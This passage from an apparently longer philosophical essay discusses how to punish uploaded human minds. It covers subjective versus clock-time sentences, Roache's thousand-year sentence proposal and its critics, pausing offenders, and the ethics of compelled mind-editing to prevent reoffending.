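Fines show why the objectivist view is attractive. A $500 fine upsets a miser more than a spendthrift, but a court that imposes it on both for the same offence has arguably treated them equally, because it has condemned both acts to the same degree. The miser's extra misery comes from his attitude to money. An objectivist can say the same about Sensitive and his attitude to prison.

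But this doesn't show that the upload's sentence should be measured in wall-clock time. Sensitive and Insensitive spend the same number of nights in their cells and differ only in how much they mind, whereas the upload and the human robber differ in how many nights they spend there. Kolber separates differences in feeling from observable differences, such as cell size. He illustrates observable differences with "truncation", an imaginary punishment in which a blade swings at everyone six feet above the ground, giving some people a breeze and decapitating others. Sentencing every robber to four wall-clock years would be similar, because speed, like height, is a physical fact that officials can measure without asking the prisoner how he feels.

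An objectivist could therefore reject Kolber's theory and still sentence the upload in subjective years. Four calendar years in prison would last 4,000 subjective years for him, and would deprive him of a thousand times as many walks, conversations and evenings with friends as a human would lose. The practical objections to adjusting sentences are also much weaker here, because an upload could hardly fake the speed of a computer that the prison controls.

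### Whether a longer experience is worse

A retributivist who cares about suffering faces a different objection. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that a pain isn't worse just because it feels longer, if its intensity and clock-time length stay the same. If he is right, an upload in a fast cell may suffer no more in a year than a human does.

Mogensen argues that beliefs about how long a pain lasted don't affect how bad it was, so someone whose pain lasted six minutes is no better off for believing that it lasted five. If felt duration matters, something in the experience itself must make the pain feel longer, and Mogensen doubts that anything that could do this would also make the pain worse.

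On the theory Mogensen calls cognitivism, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to the events around us. This would explain why a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. Mogensen finds the theory plausible but sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because thoughts move faster alongside it. The theory also implies that time would seem to pass normally for the upload in a virtual cell where everything ran at his own speed. It would drag only if he could see the street outside, and that view surely can't be what makes 4,000 years in prison worse than four.

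On another theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if we experience it in more frames. Mogensen replies that a mind with continuous experience seems possible, and that eight hours of pain would be worse for such a mind than one second. So the number of frames can't be the basic measure of how much pain there is. Frames might still matter if each frame of pain were a short burst with a moment of unconsciousness on either side, because faster frames could then fill more of an hour with pain.

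Mogensen points out that this effect would have a limit. If each burst lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, closing the gaps multiplies the amount of pain by 1 + y/x. If the bursts and gaps were equally long, speeding up a mind could at most double its pain. To make prison a thousand times worse for the upload, the gaps would have to take up 99.9% of ordinary waking life. The pain would be worse only because it filled more clock time, so even on this explanation, felt duration wouldn't matter in itself.

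This would reverse the earlier conclusion for a retributivist who wants robbers to suffer. The upload's 35 hours in prison would contain only about 35 hours' worth of suffering, so the retributivist would have a reason to demand four wall-clock years. On this view, those four years might be no worse for the upload than for the human robber, even if the upload remembered them as 4,000 years.

Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, say subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, and running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. Jason Schukraft's *The Subjective Experience of Time*, which is about animals, similarly treats the rate of experience as a factor that multiplies how good or bad an experience is. On either account, four wall-clock years would be about a thousand times worse for the upload than for a human, if prison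 were equally unpleasant throughout.

Mogensen considers a thought experiment that many people find convincing. Tiny probes record all the activity in Simone's nervous system throughout her life, and after she dies, people use the recordings to simulate her. One simulation lives her whole life in less than an hour, and another takes decades. Both have all her experiences and neither could tell how fast it was running, so it seems that neither life contains more suffering.

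Mogensen asks what it means for two experiences to be indistinguishable. We have to match the moments of one with the moments of the other. If we match them by the clock, the simulations are easy to tell apart, because after half an hour one is middle-aged and the other is still a baby. If we match them by subjective time, we assume what we were trying to prove. We could allow any one-to-one matching, but then a steady pain lasting one second would be indistinguishable from the same pain lasting two, because we can match each moment t of the shorter pain with the moment 2t of the longer one. Yet the two-second pain is surely worse.

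Mogensen also rejects the argument that the simulations must contain equal suffering because they carry out the same computation. The standard mathematical model of a computer represents a calculation as a sequence of steps and leaves out the time between them. He thinks this omission is a known weakness of the model as a description of minds, and is no evidence about whether time matters to them.

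A commenter on *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of his article, objects that reducing a processor's clock speed only lengthens the pauses between signals, without slowing the signals themselves. Such a pause seems to matter no more than a period of unconsciousness. If so, the slower simulation of Simone contains more waiting but no more pain, unlike Mogensen's steady two-second pain. The objection seems persuasive for uploads on ordinary computers, though Mogensen could reply that a conscious experience might continue through the pauses. In answer to a different commenter, who thinks that time comes in indivisible units, Mogensen suggests that changing the clock speed could spread the same computation over more or fewer units. Another reader of his paper suggests avoiding computers by imagining two identical brains, one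 of which goes through the same physical events in half the time.

Mogensen isn't certain of his conclusion. He puts the chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally at 10–30%, and says that his view is not very stable. Schukraft put the chance at 70% in 2020. Mogensen's argument is mainly about pain, and much of what is bad about prison isn't pain. Over 4,000 years, the upload would have a thousand times as many lonely evenings and hopeless plans as the human robber, and he would remember them when he got out, if he could remember that much. That seems very likely to be worse. Mogensen's argument doesn't affect reform either, because the upload would still have time to learn a trade in 35 hours.

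A court would punish the robber about a thousand times too much if it wrongly followed Mogensen and counted calendar years, or about a thousand times too little if it wrongly followed Bostrom and Shulman and counted subjective years. Anyone who thinks that excessive punishment is worse than excessive leniency should prefer subjective years while the question is open.

### Slowing the prisoner down

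The court could avoid this choice by running the upload at human speed for four years. This would not require editing his mind, because the computer would carry out the same steps at longer intervals. If his virtual cell slowed down with him, he might not notice. The table compares this sentence with the others. The last column applies to friends who keep running at a thousand times human speed.

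| Sentence | Wall-clock time | Time the prisoner lives through | Time his fast friends live through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four wall-clock years at full speed | 4 years | 4,000 years | 4,000 years |
| Four subjective years at full speed | 35 hours | 4 years | 4 years |
| Four years at human speed | 4 years | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| Paused for four years | 4 years | None | 4,000 years |

If the upload ran at human speed, his sentence would match the human robber's in most of the ways discussed so far. He would live through four years of prison, and human bank clerks would be safe from him for four years. Newspapers could report the sentence without explaining whose time it was measured in. He could talk to a human therapist, and he would miss four years of his human family's lives. The court wouldn't need to know whether Mogensen is right, because the sentence would last four years by either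 clock. A state could also use its control over a prisoner's speed to increase the penalty, by speeding him up, but here it would only remove a difference between the two robbers.

An upload whose friends ran a thousand times faster than humans would lose much more. They would live for 4,000 years while he served four, and when he came out they might have forgotten him or changed beyond recognition. His job skills would be thousands of years behind his colleagues'. On Kolber's comparative measure, this would be a far harsher punishment than the human robber's, even though his time in the cell was no worse.

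For an upload who lives and robs among other fast minds, 35 hours at full speed would be a better match for the human sentence. The case is harder if he lives among fast minds but robs humans, because protecting the humans for four years would make him miss 4,000 years of his friends' lives. As a compromise, a court could run him at ten times human speed, so that four subjective years took about five months. Humans would be safe from him for those five months, and he would miss 400 years of his friends' lives. The judge would have to choose both how long he is away and how much of that time he experiences, which are the same for a human prisoner.

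She could even set his experience to zero by pausing him. Kolber argues that a prisoner who falls into a coma isn't undergoing retributive punishment while he is unconscious, and the same seems true of a paused upload. He wouldn't suffer or learn anything while paused, and he would be punished only when he woke to find that four years had gone. But the public would be safe from him the whole time. For someone who wants only to prevent crime, pausing him would be more humane than any prison, unless his friends also ran fast and would experience a much longer separation.

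Speed would matter before the verdict too. If the police held the upload for six months to await trial, he would live through 500 years in a cell, 125 times the sentence he would get if convicted. If they released him, he would have what felt to him like centuries to commit more crimes. Fast lawyers and a fast judge could shorten the wait, but if the bank clerks were human, they would still give evidence at human speed. Slowing or pausing him until the trial would spare him the centuries in a cell, but if he were innocent and had friends who ran as fast as he did, he would still miss 500 years of their lives.

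## A thousand-year sentence served in one day

A state that can slow an upload down to match a human prisoner can also speed him up to make his punishment last longer for him. In 2013 the philosopher Rebecca Roache, in *Enhanced punishment*, considered doing this to murderers. A British court had just sentenced the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old whom they had starved and beaten to death. Both received life sentences with a minimum of thirty years. Roache found this "almost laughably inadequate", because prison would give them the food, clean cells and medical care they had denied Daniel. She also thought it was the harshest sentence available, but later accepted that British judges can rule out parole.

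Roache looked for ways to make such sentences more severe without treating anyone inhumanely. One was to extend murderers' lives so that life imprisonment lasted several hundred years, and another was to upload a murderer's mind and run it a million times faster than a human brain. A thousand subjective years would then take 0.001 calendar years, or about 8 hours 46 minutes (Roache gives eight and a half hours). A few more hours would allow several hundred years of treatment, after which the murderer could return to a body the same evening or go into exile in a simulated world.

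She doubted this would ever be feasible. The court would have to be sure that scanning a brain and simulating it moved the person onto the computer, rather than killing him or merely copying him. If the scan destroyed the brain and the upload was a new person, the state would have executed the murderer and then imprisoned an innocent person for a thousand years. If the scan left the brain intact, the human murderer would have served none of his sentence, and the court would still have to decide what to do with him.

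In "White Christmas", a 2014 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a copy and its original both suffer for one crime. The police extract a confession from a digital copy of Joe, a man who killed his former fiancée's father, and use the confession to convict the human Joe. An officer then sets the copy to experience a thousand years a minute, or 60,000 years an hour, in a simulation of the victim's house with one Christmas song on repeat. The copy remembers the killing, so it may be as guilty as the human Joe, but no court has sentenced it. Earlier in the episode, a technician makes another copy experience six months in seconds because it refuses to work.

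### Whether Roache was recommending it

An interview in the magazine *Aeon* brought the idea to the newspapers in 2014. Roache then wrote in *The future of punishment* that she endorsed none of these methods and was using them to ask what makes a punishment inhumane and whether it has to be unpleasant. She worried that states might adopt new technologies before anybody had considered the ethics. Ari Schulman disputed her account in The New Atlantis, arguing that the original post made the case for harsher punishment without giving any ethical objection to it, and that calling this exploration was a way to avoid responsibility for advocating it.

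Schulman overstates this a little, since Roache's post says that what counts as humane is debatable. But the post never argues against the methods, and Roache conceded to another reader that it was far more emotional than her usual work.

Roache had found a difficulty for retributivists. If a punishment must be both proportional to the crime and humane, then people who torture children may never get what they deserve. Retributivists therefore have a reason to want punishments that are more severe but still humane. In *More cyborg justice* (2014), Roache said her first thought was that pure retributivists would have to endorse such punishments. She is not a pure retributivist, though she told The Long and Short's *How radical life extension will transform how we think about punishment* that she doesn't think we can get away from the idea of desert.

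### Whether proportionality sets a limit

Prison sentences have always been short by the standards of Roache's example because prisoners die and prisons are expensive. In a part of the *Aeon* interview that Afflictor reproduces, Roache remarks that many people seem to get out of long punishments by dying. The Long and Short puts the British cost at more than £30,000 per prisoner per year, so thirty years cost at least £900,000 and a thousand would cost at least £30 million. Running one upload for a day might cost very little. If an official left the computer on for a week, the prisoner would serve about 19,000 years. Without these practical limits, the state would need a principle for deciding when to end a punishment.

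Roache's argument that thirty years is too short may also imply a limit on how long a sentence should be. She points out that nobody would choose Daniel's fate over his murderers' sentence. If a long period of mild suffering could balance a short period of terrible suffering, people should be indifferent between the two or split about evenly. By this test, if we kept lengthening the sentence until half of us would rather suffer what Daniel suffered, any longer sentence would be worse than the crime. But nobody knows whether that point is at a hundred years or ten thousand, and we can hardly imagine either well enough to choose. Perhaps there is no such point, because no amount of decent imprisonment, even centuries of it, is as bad as what happened to Daniel.

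The test also assumes that a punishment should be as bad as the crime. David Wallace, commenting on Roache's original post, argued that the law has already rejected this. Whips, racks and starvation diets would make any sentence much worse, but Britain refuses to use them even on people who have done comparable things to others. On this view, retribution requires a penalty that is very severe in absolute terms, as thirty years in prison surely is. Matching the victim's suffering wouldn't require uploading, because these older methods could already do it.

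Roache replied that there might be punishments harsher than today's harshest sentences that still fall short of torture, and that technology could make them possible. This reply has some force for the thousand-year sentence. The rack is cruel from the first minute, but a prison inspector could approve of each day of this sentence, taken on its own. If the state may impose about 30 years of such days, we need some explanation of why it may not impose 1,000.

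Ranking crimes by seriousness doesn't limit how severe sentences can be, because a scale with a thousand years at the top could still rank every crime correctly. Von Hirsch could object only that such a heavy threat would drown out the law's moral appeal.

Deterrence also gives little reason to impose more than thirty years. To a potential murderer who discounts subjective years at 5%, thirty years weigh as much as 16 undiscounted years and a thousand weigh as much as 20, so the longer sentence is only about a quarter more threatening.

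### Whether it would be torture

Owen Schaefer, another commenter on the original post, pointed out that extra years in prison may not be a punishment. Most prisoners facing execution try hard to get a life sentence instead, so they seem to prefer life in prison to death. If so, extending a murderer's life in prison could benefit him. Making the extra years worse than being dead would remove that problem, but Schaefer thought this would be psychological torture.

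His dilemma is even harder to avoid for an upload. An ordinary prisoner spends part of his limited life in a cell, whereas Roache's murderer would spend a single day of it there and experience a thousand additional years. If those years were even barely worth living, the sentence might benefit him. If they were not, Roache would reject the sentence too, because she told Schaefer that she doesn't condone making prisoners' lives that bad. She could say that the sentence still harms him by returning him to a home and friends he can barely remember. But then the punishment consists mostly of damage to his mind, which isn't what makes ordinary imprisonment acceptable.

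Luke Davies argues in *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment* (Practical Ethics) that these sentences would be torture and that the state should prohibit them. He is especially worried about a drug that speeds up thought while the world carries on at its normal pace, leaving the prisoner alone with his thoughts. An upload running a million times faster than a human would face an extreme version of this. If a human guard took one second to say good morning, the upload would wait more than eleven days for the greeting to end.

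The prisoner would need company that ran as fast as he did. If the guards and therapists were conscious, they would also have to live through the thousand years, in shifts, though they had committed no crime. If they were mindless programs, the prisoner would spend a thousand years without meeting another conscious being.

In the part of the interview that Gizmodo published, Roache says she found no prison that slowed down its inmates' sense of time. But she says interrogators sometimes use constant or unusual light so that people can't tell what time of day it is. This weakens their grip on reality and makes them more dependent on the interrogator.

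Davies admits that he has no principle for telling a severe punishment from torture. Anders Sandberg, one of Roache's co-authors, asked him whether "grossly inhumane" expresses anything more than current cultural standards. Roache also suspects that much of what we call humane is only familiar, and she finds it horrifying that the state can lock up young people until they die. Davies and Sandberg agree that a sentence several times longer than today's average life would be inhumane now, but could be permissible in a society where people normally lived that long. That might make a thousand years acceptable for uploads who live for many thousands of years. It doesn't justify the sentence in Roache's case, where the state uploads a human who expected to live for about eighty years so that it can punish him.

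Courts have had to decide whether length alone can make a sentence inhuman. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Vinter and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013), three murderers challenged whole life orders, under which only terminal illness or serious incapacity could in practice lead to release. The judges agreed that a grossly disproportionate sentence would violate the ban on inhuman and degrading treatment, but said such sentences would be rare. They ruled for the prisoners instead because a life sentence must allow some prospect of release and a review of whether detention is still justified. Otherwise a prisoner could never atone, however much he changed. The judges found clear international support for holding the first review within 25 years.

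Roache's murderer would reach the twenty-fifth year of his sentence about 13 minutes after the computer started. A human judge would have to pause him to consider his case, and regular reviews would make the sentence take longer than a day.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Bissonnette* (2022) concerned a man who had murdered six people at a mosque in Quebec City. Canadian law allowed a judge to make him wait 150 years for parole. The court unanimously struck this law down, partly because a wait longer than any human life is absurd. It also held that a life sentence without a realistic chance of parole is degrading, because it assumes from the start that the offender can never be rehabilitated.

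Uploading would remove the absurdity, since an upload could serve all 150 years. The second objection doesn't apply directly either, because Roache's prisoner is certain to be released. But if he sincerely repented in his fortieth year, he would still have 960 years to serve, and the reasons both courts gave for letting a prisoner's progress count would apply to each of those years.

The Asper Centre, a Canadian constitutional rights group, says that Canadian courts must now examine the nature of a punishment before they ask whether it is grossly disproportionate. So even if a retributivist proved that a murderer deserved a thousand years, that would not show that the state may impose them. The ban on degrading treatment therefore sets a firmer limit than proportionality does, though it more clearly limits how long a state may ignore a prisoner's progress than how many years it may impose.

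### The prisoner at the end of the day

If the sentence began at nine in the morning, the murderer would have served five hundred years by about twenty-five past one. By then his guilt might have faded, like that of Khoury and Matheson's conquistador Leon, and the rest of the punishment would fall on someone who deserved very little of it. Leon changed by living in the world, and five hundred years of identical days might change a prisoner less. But a humanlike memory would probably not hold a thousand years, so he could easily forget the murder. The victim's relatives, for whom only a day had passed, would then be condemning a man who didn't remember it.

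A state could prevent this by restoring the prisoner from his original scan every thirty years and starting again. Thirty-three rounds would add up to almost a thousand years, and each prisoner would remember the murder clearly. But each would serve only thirty years before the state deleted him, so nobody would serve the long sentence the proposal was meant to impose.

The extra time might reform people whom nobody can reform now. Roache mentions elderly psychopathic serial killers, but asks whether it would be fair to hold someone for centuries on the chance that treatment works. The public's safety would depend heavily on that treatment, because a sentence that ends the same evening protects people for less than a day. A wrongly convicted person would serve the full thousand years before a lawyer could file an appeal.

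### Thirty years without experience

The court could instead pause the murderer for thirty years. Roache mentions a novel by Vernor Vinge in which the authorities delay criminals' punishment by freezing them in time. In *Punishment and the Body*, Belshaw proposes considering enforced coma as an alternative to prison for human offenders.

Pausing protects the public as well as a prison does, and costs little more than storing a file. But the offender feels nothing, so the people Gray calls subjectivists would hardly count the thirty years themselves as punishment. The years would not reform him either. A human released after thirty years is older and often less inclined to violence, but the paused murderer wakes exactly as he was when he was sentenced, just as dangerous and still fully connected to the man who committed the crime.

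A human in a coma keeps ageing, so thirty years of it would use up much of his life. A paused upload loses no subjective years, but he does lose his place among other people. His parents may have died, his children may be older than he is, and his job may no longer exist. He has also lost thirty years in which he could have apologised to his victim's family, some of whom may have died in that time.

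How much an offender loses by being paused for thirty years depends on who is waiting for him. If his whole family were uploads, they could pause themselves too and wake up with him, and he would lose little besides his job and thirty years of news. An offender with no family might even welcome the chance to see the future. One with a young human daughter would miss her entire childhood and, as he experienced it, wake a moment later to find her grown.

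If new evidence cleared him after ten years, the state could wake him at once. He would have no memories of prison to recover from, but he could not get back the ten years he had missed of his daughter's life.

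## An offender whose mind is edited to prevent reoffending

A paused offender wakes up exactly as dangerous as he was before. An edited one might not be dangerous at all, and the change could take seconds. Consider Victor, an upload who runs at human speed and has a robot body. He beats a stranger almost to death because he thinks the man laughed at him. Victor has boxed since he was a boy, has a violent temper and isn't sorry, because he believes that anyone who lets an insult pass is worthless. A court would normally send him to prison for eight years. Instead, a technician offers the court four edits. She could:

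- delete his skill at boxing
- weaken his rage
- make him feel remorse for the attack
- replace his moral values, including his view of insults, with those of a gentle person

If the court ordered any of these without his free consent, it would be compelled editing.

Crude versions of this kind of editing already exist for humans. *If we don't have consent, we need to have beneficence* reports that British courts can require offenders who abuse drugs to take an opioid substitute, and that some American and European jurisdictions can require sex offenders to take drugs that suppress their sex drive. In *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, Douglas (2014) expects more such drugs, and mentions evidence that some antidepressants reduce aggression and that the drug divalproex makes adolescents with explosive tempers less impulsive. All of these drugs act on urges, and no court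 can yet order a skill deleted or a belief installed.

### Treatment, mutilation or replacement

An edit might be treatment, which leaves Victor better able to live his own life, or mutilation, which takes away something he had good reason to keep. An extreme edit might destroy Victor and create someone else with his memories. To tell these cases apart, we can ask whether he consented, whether the edit changed his mind without giving him reasons, which capacities he lost, and how closely the person who wakes up is connected to the offender.

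Consent affects how bad each of the four edits is, but it doesn't distinguish them, since the offender could agree to any of them or refuse. Deleting a boxer's skill at his request doesn't mutilate him, just as a vasectomy doesn't mutilate a patient who asks for one.

Deleting Victor's boxing skill without his consent would leave most of him intact. It would prevent crime only by incapacitating him, because his temper and his view of insults would stay the same. He could still attack someone with a bottle, and he could learn to box again unless the court also banned him from training. If boxing was his living, or the one thing he was proud of, the edit would resemble cutting off a thief's hand, and "mutilation" seems the right word. Deleting a terrorist's knowledge of how to build a bomb would be much easier to defend, because he has no innocent use for it.

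Weakening Victor's rage is the best option for treatment. The legal scholar Elizabeth Shaw considers drugs with this kind of effect in *The Right to Bodily Integrity and the Rehabilitation of Offenders* (2016). She argues that if a drug only made an offender's preferences more like those of a typical non-offender, he would be as free as the non-offender. But if it made him so afraid of reoffending that he couldn't choose to do it, he would be less free. She adds that natural changes in brain chemistry make people less inclined to violence as they age, and nobody thinks this threatens their agency. By this standard, the technician should bring Victor's temper down only to the ordinary range. If he could no longer get angry when someone attacked his daughter, he would have lost a capacity that most people need.

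Remorse normally comes from realising that you did something wrong. If the technician made Victor feel the pain of remorse without changing his beliefs, he would feel dreadful whenever he thought of the man he beat, but he would still think the man deserved it. The pain would be like a headache, and he would have every reason to look for a cure. If she also made him believe that the attack was wrong, his remorse would make sense to him, but she would have started to replace his values.

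The philosopher Gulzaar Barn has imagined a different way to produce remorse, a "virtual punishment" that simulates the offender's crime as if someone were committing it against him. This would hurt Victor too, but it would show him something about what he did and leave him to draw the conclusion, whereas implanted remorse gives him the conclusion without the evidence. In *Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives and Bodily Integrity*, Douglas (2016) thinks virtual punishment is worse than a rehabilitative drug, partly because it presumably inflicts suffering on purpose. The same objection applies to implanted remorse.

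Replacing Victor's values is the edit most likely to destroy him. On Parfit's account, he would survive if he kept at least half of the direct psychological connections that hold from one day to the next in almost everybody's life. If the technician changed only his moral values, Victor would keep his memories, his friends, his taste in music and his way of telling a joke, so he would probably survive by that standard. Shaw mentions the road to Damascus, and we don't usually think that Saint Paul's sudden conversion there ended his life and replaced him with someone else.

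But a convert's new values usually grow out of his old ones. Paul was as zealous for the Church as he had been against it, whereas Victor's new values would come from the technician. If she also rewrote his ambitions, affections and temperament, eventually fewer than half of the usual psychological connections would remain. The state would then have executed Victor rather than rehabilitated him, and released an innocent stranger who remembered his life. A court that wants to reform Victor himself should therefore choose the smallest edit that would prevent him from reoffending.

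| Edit | Does it bypass his reasons? | What he loses | Connection to his earlier self | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the skill | Yes, though no argument could remove a skill | A skill, perhaps a career | Almost complete | Incapacitation, or mutilation if the skill mattered to him |
| Weakening the rage | Yes, though he can weigh reasons better afterwards | Little, if his temper stays in the ordinary range | Almost complete | Treatment |
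| Implanting remorse | Yes, although remorse should be a response to reasons | Peace of mind | Almost complete | A painful imitation of reform |
| Replacing the values | Yes | His own judgement of what matters | Weaker, perhaps broken | Mutilation, or killing him and creating someone else |

### Why the body might deserve more protection than freedom of movement

Most writers on human offenders have assumed that a court needs an offender's valid consent before giving him a drug to reform him. Thomas Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, challenged this assumption by comparing the drug with prison. It would be seriously wrong to lock up an innocent man without his consent, but states imprison burglars without theirs, and most people approve. Committing a crime therefore seems to make someone liable to things his rights would otherwise rule out, and Douglas asks why it doesn't also make him liable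 to be given a drug without his consent.

To keep the comparison fair, he imagines "minimal incarceration", in a prison that severely restricts movement and company but is no more dangerous than life outside. Prisoners there can still study, see their lawyers and take part in politics. He also assumes that in both cases the state wants to rehabilitate the offender, or to achieve whatever goal rehabilitation serves.

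One reply is that an injection interferes with a person's body, while prison only confines it. Douglas answers that the reasons for believing in a right to bodily integrity also support rights to free movement and association. Most people find it abhorrent to inject or imprison an innocent person against his will, even for a good cause, and both interfere with his control over his own life. If committing a crime weakens an offender's right to move freely, we need a reason to think it doesn't equally weaken his right over his body. Anyone who thinks only the injection requires consent has to defend what Douglas calls the Robustness Claim, that it takes a more serious crime to lose protection against injections than against prison.

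Douglas looks for support for this claim in cases that don't involve crime. He imagines that Jill has a new strain of Ebola, and the only way to stop her spreading it is to quarantine her for three months against her will. Jane has the same strain, but the only way to stop her spreading it is to inject her with a drug that makes her non-infectious without curing her. Douglas thinks it isn't clear that the epidemic would have to be worse to justify injecting Jane than to justify confining Jill. He also doubts that a safe injection does more harm than prison, which breaks up relationships and ends careers.

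Killing, torture and public humiliation are wrong even as responses to terrible crimes, perhaps because they attack the offender's agency, either by damaging it or by expressing contempt for it. Douglas argues that an injection needn't do either more than prison does. Prison can also cause depression or paranoia, and guards can treat prisoners like dangerous animals.

Shaw replies with two cases. Anne, who is eleven, keeps taking serious risks, and her parents could stop her by either grounding or hitting her. Joe sometimes loses consciousness at the wheel, and the authorities could either ban him from driving or forcibly inject him with a drug that keeps him awake on car journeys. In both cases, Shaw thinks it would be better to restrict movement than to interfere with the body. Douglas agrees but gives other explanations. Hitting Anne would deliberately cause her pain, which an injection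 need not do. Banning Joe from driving may not infringe his freedom of movement. Similarly, if the only car Joe's brother could afford was a danger to others, the state could stop him from driving it without infringing his freedom of movement.

Shaw mainly objects that forcibly injecting someone with a mind-altering drug shows more disrespect than locking her up, whatever the official who does it privately thinks of her. Secretly operating on an unconscious patient who would have refused wrongs her badly, even if she never finds out, whereas locking a sleeping person in her room and unlocking the door before she wakes seems to wrong her much less. Shaw also says that injecting an offender sends the message that the offender's moral motivation is so poor that the state has to re-engineer it. Douglas replies that this message concerns the offender's mind, not her body, and that it might be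 true. Prison might send an equally insulting message, that the offender isn't fit to live among other people.

Shaw and Douglas also disagree about whether people mind physical restriction or forced medication more. Shaw cites a study in which most psychiatric patients who had experienced some form of control preferred seclusion or physical restraint to forced medication. Douglas answers that these patients were in Swiss hospitals in 1981, when the drugs had worse side effects, and that seclusion was a smaller loss for people who were already confined. The patients may also have objected to the drugs' effects on their minds.

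The part of this debate about interfering with the body doesn't apply to Victor, because the technician never touches his robot body. Douglas makes a similar point about transcranial direct current stimulation, which sends a very weak current into the human brain through electrodes on the scalp. He thinks that if it could suppress violent impulses, it would invade the body about as much as turning on a light to wake someone, since light also enters the skull through the eyes. In *Neurointerventions in Criminal Justice*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2023) argue that how seriously an intervention infringes bodily integrity depends on its type, and that its mental effects may affect how serious the infringement is. Nearly all the remaining objections to editing an upload concern those mental effects.

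### A right against interference with the mind

In 2014 Douglas thought the most promising defence of requiring consent would appeal to a right to mental integrity, but that philosophers had done little to show such a right exists. The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel had begun to make the case. They argue that the law protects bodies thoroughly but minds incompletely. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right* (Douglas and Forsberg 2021) reports that Bublitz and Merkel want the law to recognise a right to mental self-determination, which would include freedom from mental manipulation and from severe interference by the state and others. They think influences that alter a person's mind directly are much harder to justify than those he takes in through the senses and can think about.

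Such a right needs limits, because we change each other's minds all the time. In *Protecting Minds*, Douglas (2026) defends a right against some actions that alter our mental states through processes that are insensitive to the reasons for and against the change. If a friend tries to persuade Victor that insults don't matter, she will succeed only if he finds her reasons convincing. The technician could make him peaceful or murderous with equal ease, whatever he thought about it. All four edits would therefore infringe the right unless he consented.

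This brings back Douglas's original question, whether crime weakens this right as it weakens freedom of movement. One reason to think it doesn't is that editing may remove the offender's wish to object, though he is the person best placed to complain about what the state did. An imprisoned offender can still object every day, and may persuade a court that his imprisonment was a mistake.

But this reason doesn't apply equally to every edit. According to Vallentyne's summary in *Neurointerventions*, David Birks and Alena Buyx argue that compulsory interventions are wrong, other things being equal, because they intentionally interfere with mental states that aren't bad. Victor's love of boxing isn't bad in itself, but his urge to beat anyone who laughs at him surely is. Their objection would apply to a drug that dulled all his feelings, but it might not apply to an edit that removed only the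 urge.

### The right to be punished

The American philosopher Herbert Morris gave a different reason for preferring prison in "Persons and Punishment" (1968). He argued that offenders have a right to be punished, which follows from their right to be treated as persons. He compared a society that punishes people for what they choose to do with one that regards crime as a symptom and tries to cure it. In the second society, the length of a cure need not match the seriousness of the crime. Officials have less reason to insist on a fair trial, since they think they are helping. They also have no reason to wait for a crime, just as doctors try to treat a disease before it does harm.

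This last worry is more serious for digital minds. Suppose somebody made a hundred copies of Victor a week before the attack, all with his temper and his view of insults. A court that punishes people for their choices would leave the copies alone because they have done nothing wrong, but a court that tries to cure people would want to edit them all immediately.

In "The Moral Education Theory of Punishment" (1984), Jean Hampton compared punishment to an electric fence. A cow learns only that leaving the field hurts, but a person can also ask why somebody put the fence there. Hampton thought punishment should teach the offender that the act was wrong, and that the state must leave him free to reject the lesson. Editing Victor's values would remove his desire to offend without teaching him that lesson or leaving him free to reject it.

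Duff also holds that punishment should try to persuade the offender but leave him free to remain unpersuaded. On his view, an offender has to repent for himself. If the technician implants remorse, Victor feels it without having done the work of repenting, and his apology would mean little to the man he beat.

If Victor is left free to remain unpersuaded, he might put another stranger in hospital, and it is hard to tell that stranger that Victor's moral development mattered more. But someone who agrees with Hampton and Duff could still accept the weaker edit. If Victor loses control whenever anyone criticises him, he can't listen to censure, and calming him would let him do the moral work himself. On this view, weakening his rage could prepare him for punishment, while implanting remorse or replacing his values would make punishment pointless.

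### After a successful edit

Suppose the technician weakens Victor's rage and replaces his view of insults one morning. By noon everyone, including the man he beat, is sure that he will never attack anyone again. Eight years in prison would no longer reform him or protect the public. The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair (2019) objects that Douglas has to treat punishment as purely rehabilitative. Douglas assumes only that rehabilitation, or the crime prevention it serves, is important enough to justify imprisoning someone. The objection still shows why the edit can't simply replace the prison sentence, because if prison has other purposes, Victor may still have to serve his time.

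A retributivist wants Victor to serve eight years because of what he did. Pummer's repentant killer reformed through his own efforts and still deserved twenty years, according to Desert. Victor did nothing to reform himself, so his case for leniency looks even weaker. But if Khoury and Matheson are right that blame can fade as a person changes, the technician's edit may have reduced what Victor deserves by removing the traits that led to the attack. Victor also didn't arrange the edit to escape punishment, like an offender who deletes his own memories, because the court chose it.

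A retributivist who accepted their view would have to insist that the offender serve his prison sentence before the edit. The state would then keep a man violent for eight years, among other prisoners, so that he remained guilty enough to punish. It is hard to believe that justice could require this, which seems a good reason to give up either the demand for the full sentence or the view that an edit can reduce guilt.

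Deterrence gives a better reason for some time in prison. If the only penalty for assault were an edit that took a morning, people with short tempers would have less to fear. The edit might still frighten someone who thought losing his values was a kind of death. But someone who had always wished he were calmer would see it as free therapy, and might even commit a crime to get it. The state could remove that incentive by offering the same edit to anyone who asked.

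The censure view supports a sentence too. If a human served eight years for the same assault and Victor went free the same day, the court would seem to condemn Victor's crime much less. The court might count the edit as part of his punishment. By von Hirsch's quality-of-life measure, the loss of his boxing career could count, but not the loss of a temper that had ruined his life. Dore-Horgan (2022) argues in *Do Criminal Offenders Have a Right to Neurorehabilitation?* that offenders have a moral right to be offered such interventions. If so, the state owes Victor the offer, and it would be odd to treat something it owes him as a penalty.

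A negative retributivist would probably give Victor a short sentence, just long enough to deter others, and make him compensate the man he beat. Victor would owe this compensation whatever the edit did, because he owes it for the injuries and it doesn't depend on his character.

### Agreeing to an edit to avoid prison

The court could let Victor choose between the edit and the eight years instead of imposing the edit. Courts and parole boards often offer human offenders drugs in this way. Critics say the choice isn't free. Douglas quotes the legal writer Kari Vanderzyl, who calls the offer of castration in place of a long sentence "inherently coercive", and William Green, who argues that a convicted rapist can't give voluntary consent to it because the loss of liberty is so great.

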